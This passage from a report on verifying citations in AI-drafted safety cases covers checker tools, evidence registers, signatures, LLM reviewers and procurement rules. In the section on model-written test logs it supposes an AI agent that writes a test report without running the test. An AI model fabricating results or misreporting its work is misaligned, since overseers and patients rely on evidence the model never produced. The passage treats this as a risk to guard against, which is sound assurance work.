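| Look up the item in the manufacturer's records or the text of the standard | TR-118, clause 19.7, the fault tree calculation | Any real item, whatever the draft attributes to it |
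| Read the cited passage beside the claim | Clause 12.4, protocol TP-22 | A genuine result for a different version |
| Ask someone who knows the pump whether the item applies | TR-067 | A convincing report of a test nobody ran |
| Trace the item to the people and equipment that produced it | TR-118, if a model has also written the report | A real test that someone did badly |

### Looking up published sources

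A reviewer or a program can check whether a published source exists by searching for it in an index of real publications. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), a paper about one such program, recommends this over asking a language model whether a reference is real, which is what Schwartz did with *Varghese*.

*HalluCiteChecker* (2026) divides the automatic version of this task into extraction, recognition and matching. Zhao and colleagues describe the matching in more detail. A typical checker works like this:

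1. The program finds the reference list in the document and separates the entries.
2. It splits each entry into fields such as title, authors, year and DOI, a permanent identifier for published work.
3. It searches for matching records. Zhao and colleagues' program looks up the DOI if there is one, then searches two databases by title and takes up to five candidates from each.
4. It scores how closely each candidate matches the reference, then labels the reference as real, fabricated or unresolved.

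A garbled title can stop a program from confirming a reference to a real paper. Zhao and colleagues' program scores a reference 0.76 if the authors, year and journal are correct but the title is only 60% similar to the true one. That score is too low to confirm the reference, so a person has to check it.

Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of the program's labels by hand. Of 32 references the program had labelled real, 31 were real and one remained uncertain. Of 33 it had labelled fabricated, 29 were fabricated, two were real and two remained uncertain.

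Other tools raised far more false alarms on finished documents. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors, faulty DOIs and untraceable works.

| Tool | Problem references missed (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
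|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 (3%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 2 (6%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 4 (12%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 9 (27%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 (45%) | 20 (28%) |

The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. HalRef is designed for the layout of one family of conference papers, which may explain some of its errors.

False alarms matter more when false citations are rare. If RefChecker had the same error rates on 400 references, five of them false, it would flag about 205, and about 200 of those flags would be false alarms. HalluCiteChecker would flag about 114 but would probably miss two of the five.

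Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty extraction from PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. *CiteAudit* likewise finds that checkers make mistakes on untidy references. The references were probably easier for Zhao and colleagues' program to check because their prompts asked for them in fixed fields. A company can get the same advantage if its drafting tool stores each source's title, author and date separately.

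These tools are little help with confidential test reports, which public indexes do not list. A checker would flag both the genuine TR-067 and the invented TR-118.

### Drafting from an evidence register

For internal documents, the equivalent of a public index is an evidence register, a controlled list of the items a project holds. An entry might give a report's number, title and version, the firmware it covers and the file's location. Anyone who looked for TR-118 in the pump's register would see that the last report is TR-104.

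The drafting tool confines a draft to registered items by giving the model the list and using ordinary software to reject any citation to an item that isn't on it. An instruction in the prompt is not enough, since Yu and colleagues found that models sometimes ignored the notation their prompts specified. The tool should also accept "no suitable item" as an answer, because otherwise the model may cite the closest entry, such as TR-067, when none fits.

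Once the model has chosen an entry, the software can insert its number and title, so the model can't garble them. Ordinary reference software can also format citations from stored fields. Deloitte's team used chatbots for this.

Each entry can also include a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's exact contents. If someone changes a single digit in TR-067, its hash will be different. The reviewer's software can recalculate the hash before approval to confirm that the file is the one the company registered.

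A matching hash does not show that the contents are true, because an invented report has a hash too. *CheckIfExist* (2026) points out a similar weakness in reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote, which store made-up references beside real ones without warning. Someone other than the drafter should therefore approve new entries, and the drafting tool should not have permission to add them.

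### Comparing the passage with the claim

A registered report may still not support the sentence that cites it. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), distinguishes hallucinations, which are invented information, from distortions, which misrepresent the meaning, emphasis or implications of real information. A misattributed citation is often a distortion, which a lookup can't detect.

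The drafter can record the page and exact passage behind each citation. A program can then search the source for those words, which would have exposed the invented quotation from *Amato* in Deloitte's report. A person then compares the passage with the claim. For TP-22, even a reader who knows nothing about pumps would see that the passage describes a test planned for next quarter, while the draft says the test is complete.

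For important claims, the reader should also check more than the cited passage. The sentence "flow stopped within half a second" may appear on page 4, while a note on page 9 explains that the sensor was faulty. A language model can help compare the claim with the source because it can work from the supplied text instead of memory, but it will miss the note if it is given only page 4.

### Deciding whether the item applies and is still in force

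Software can easily flag that TR-067 covers firmware 3.1 and the safety case covers 4.2. Whether that matters depends on what the engineers changed. If they had only translated the menus, the old accuracy test might still be good evidence, but they rewrote the motor control, so the pump needs a new test. Whoever decides whether the old test still applies should therefore have the list of changes as well as the report, and should know enough about the pump to understand both.

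In an example from the FRC, an auditor gives an AI tool last year's memo as background. Some of the memo is out of date, so the tool's output leaves out important considerations. The output could agree with the memo throughout and still be wrong about the company.

Checking whether a source is still in force is usually simpler. A standards publisher's catalogue lists withdrawn editions, and a register can hold a calibration certificate's expiry date. The newest edition isn't always the right one, because a regulator may have agreed to assess the product against an earlier edition. A source can lapse while a document awaits approval, so the team should repeat this check just before issuing the document.

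### When a model has written the test log

Suppose the company asks an AI agent to run the door test, and the agent writes report TR-118 without running the test. An administrator then registers the file. The register now contains TR-118, the hash matches, the passage supports the claim and the firmware version is correct, so the invented report fails only the provenance check.

A laboratory can use a secret key to sign its output files digitally. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This check would expose an agent that wrote the report itself, provided the agent could not use the laboratory's key, but it would not expose a laboratory that signed invented results.

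Raw data is harder to invent consistently. A flow sensor might record a hundred readings a second, with times and a serial number that the reviewer can check against the test equipment booking and the calibration certificate. But a model can invent readings and times too, so the reviewer should get the data directly from the instrument or laboratory, not from the drafter.

The most direct check is to repeat the test. If someone opens the pump's door and the drug keeps flowing for two seconds, the claim is false no matter what TR-118 contains. If the flow stops within half a second, the new result supports the claim, but the original test may never have happened, so the safety case should cite the new test.

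The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects drug makers to check suppliers' test results. In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, the FDA objected that the company relied on its suppliers' test certificates without confirming at suitable intervals that their analyses were reliable. It did not allege that any certificate was false. A pump manufacturer could apply the same principle by repeating a few of a supplier's tests before routinely accepting its reports.

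### Language models as reviewers of assurance cases

Yu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash could review assurance cases written in GSN. They converted five published cases to text. These covered a car's lane management system, Baidu Apollo's trajectory prediction, a generic painkiller pump, a messaging server and a highly automated car. The models reviewed four of the cases, and the fifth served as a worked example in some prompts.

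Each model applied four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether a counterargument defeats it. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, the models produced 960 reviews.

One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. The table shows the ratings, averaged over the four criteria, for the fullest prompt, which included step-by-step instructions and a worked example. Coherence mainly measures freedom from hallucination.

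| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The models wrote detailed reviews that were only moderately useful, partly because they criticised the cases over supporting documents that nobody had given them. The researchers had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so the ratings can't be used to work out what share each model found.

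One false criticism concerned the painkiller pump, whose safety case has two goals labelled G3. "Overinfusion is mitigated" has nothing beneath it, while "Underinfusion is mitigated" has further goals and evidence. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the missing support for overinfusion. Gemini flagged both goals as lacking evidence, apparently because of the duplicate label. A developer who trusted that review would look for underinfusion evidence that is already in the case.

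The models also missed some duplicate labels and some goals marked as undeveloped. An ordinary program could list all of these from the diagram file, so there is little reason to use a language model for that part of the review.

DeepSeek-R1 detected the overinfusion problem because the argument had a gap. If a drafting model had filled that gap with a citation to "TR-118", the reviewing model would have had no gap to detect and no records to search for the report. Newer models would probably write better reviews, but they would still need access to those records.

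### Is a second model an independent check?

A company might ask one model to draft the safety case and a model from another developer to check it. Bloomfield compared two models' objections to the same project report and saw some value in a second opinion, but warned that shared problems in their training data make the models less independent.

Experiments on model "judges", which assess other models' answers, support his warning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. The paper also finds that the effect is stronger when both models come from the same developer or family.

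Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts a correlation *ρ* among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

**n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5 effective votes, which matches the paper's figure. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports only 2.0 to 2.5 for nine judges from seven model families. The judges did natural language inference, which mostly means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking whether a passage supports a claim. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single judge.

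The same correlation affects how many false citations two checkers both miss. Suppose each checker misses 20% of them. If their errors are independent, 4% will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, the share rises to 0.2² + 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 7%. The second checker still helps, but less than it would if the errors were independent.

The correlation can also make a draft seem to have fewer problems than it does. Bloomfield tried estimating the total number of problems with a method biologists use for fish populations, which multiplies the lengths of two lists and divides by the number of items they share. If two models each find 20 problems and share 10, the estimate is 40. If similar training makes them share 15, the estimate falls to about 27, although the document hasn't improved. Bloomfield described his result as not meaningful but a hint of a possible approach.

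A team could test its own checkers by planting false citations in a copy of an old safety case and counting how many each checker finds. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate judges' accuracy and identify their shared mistakes.

The calculations assume that each checker has some way to detect the error. For TR-118, searching the register is a better check than asking a second model that can't access it.

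### Rules for suppliers and staff

In comments quoted by iAfrica, the researcher Chiara Gallese blamed the false sources in ENISA's reports on the agency's lack of a mandatory verification step, provenance checks and a clear rule for AI use. Some governments and regulators have since introduced or clarified such rules.

Newfoundland and Labrador changed its tender terms after the story about Deloitte's health workforce plan. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* reports that the province first changed its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the story, and made further changes to tender documents and forms on 15 January 2026. Bidders must now "fully declare all intended or potential uses" of AI in the work. The province can assess AI risks before or after awarding a contract, and can require a supplier to restrict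 or disable AI functions. The minister responsible, Barry Petten, said the province may also audit a supplier's use of AI.

The Canadian Press's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) reports that Deloitte's 2023 contract had no AI provisions. It also found that Alberta asks companies to be able to explain and document their AI use, while Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no such provisions in their procurement documents.

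The new terms close that gap, but the wording quoted in these reports does not require a supplier to confirm that its sources exist. A supplier could declare its AI use in full and still deliver invented references. The terms also apply only to suppliers. The province's Education Accord contained AI-generated errors too, and its authors said these were probably introduced within government after the draft was submitted.

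Purolea's owner had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and production records. In a warning letter, the FDA treated her failure to review them as a breach of existing manufacturing rules. It required an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear any AI output used in such work. According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

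The company had also sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. The owner told inspectors she didn't know the law required validation because the AI agent had never told her. Checking citations would not have revealed the omission, since there was no false sentence to check. A reviewer also has to go through the list of requirements and check that the draft covers each one.

*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance that the FRC published for audit firms in March 2026 as the first from any audit regulator. The guidance covers errors by a single model and "amplification risk", in which later steps in a system magnify a small early error. The accompanying *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) groups the safeguards into system design, certification, staff education and human review, and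 leaves the extent of each to professional judgement. This flexibility suits firms with different tools, but it sets no minimum number of sources for a reviewer to open.

### Whether signed statements change behaviour

A client could go further and require a signed statement that someone opened every cited source. The argument for this has three premises:

- People take more care over a specific act that they must personally confirm.
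- A false statement about that act is easier to prove and punish than general carelessness.
- A disclosure of where AI was used helps reviewers decide what to check.

One objection to requiring a signature is that signatures and policies did not prevent the earlier failures. LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury, and staff at Deloitte and Sullivan & Cromwell did not follow their firms' AI policies. People may well sign a new form without checking the citations, especially if it is a box at the end of a long document.

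A manager can sign a general statement such as "the contents are accurate" in the sincere belief that a colleague has checked. A record that lists, for each citation, who opened the source, when, and which passage supports the claim is better evidence of checking. Nobody can complete it honestly without opening the sources, and a reviewer can test it by opening a few of them and looking for the passages. A dishonest or hurried drafter could still ask a model to fill in the record, so it is useful only if someone tests it.

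Disclosure of AI use needs similar detail, which Deloitte's corrected report apparently lacked. With a list of tasks, such as "summarised court cases" or "completed footnotes", a reviewer would know where to look. But people may be less honest about using AI if only those who admit it face extra checks. Clients can reduce the incentive to hide it by applying the same source checks to every document.

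None of these rules comes with a count of false citations before and after it was adopted, so it is reasonable, but unproven, to expect that they make drafters more careful. A stronger reason to keep a detailed record is that it speeds up the reviewer's work even if the drafter is no more careful.

### A checking procedure

A review team could combine these methods as follows.

1. List every evidence citation in the draft beside the claim it supports, including those in tables, diagrams and ordinary sentences. Compare the claims with the list of requirements to find anything missing.
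2. Look up every item in the evidence register, a public index or the text of the standard. Obtain the file itself and check its hash, version and status. If an item can't be found, mark the claim as unsupported until someone produces it.
3. Rank the claims by the harm that could follow if they were false. For the pump, the door test and the delivery accuracy test would come near the top because either error could lead to a fatal dose.
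4. For the highest-ranked claims, open every source and record the supporting passage. Ask someone who knows the system, and did not draft the text, to confirm that the source applies to this version and use.
5. Trace the most critical results to raw data obtained from the laboratory or instrument. Repeat a test where that is cheap or where the record looks doubtful.
6. Open a random sample of the remaining sources. If one turns out to be false, check everything from the same drafter, tool or drafting session.
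7. When a citation fails, return to the claim before looking for a replacement source. Run the missing test, weaken the claim or delete it.
8. Repeat the lookup on the final file after all editing and formatting, and compare any changed claims with their sources again.
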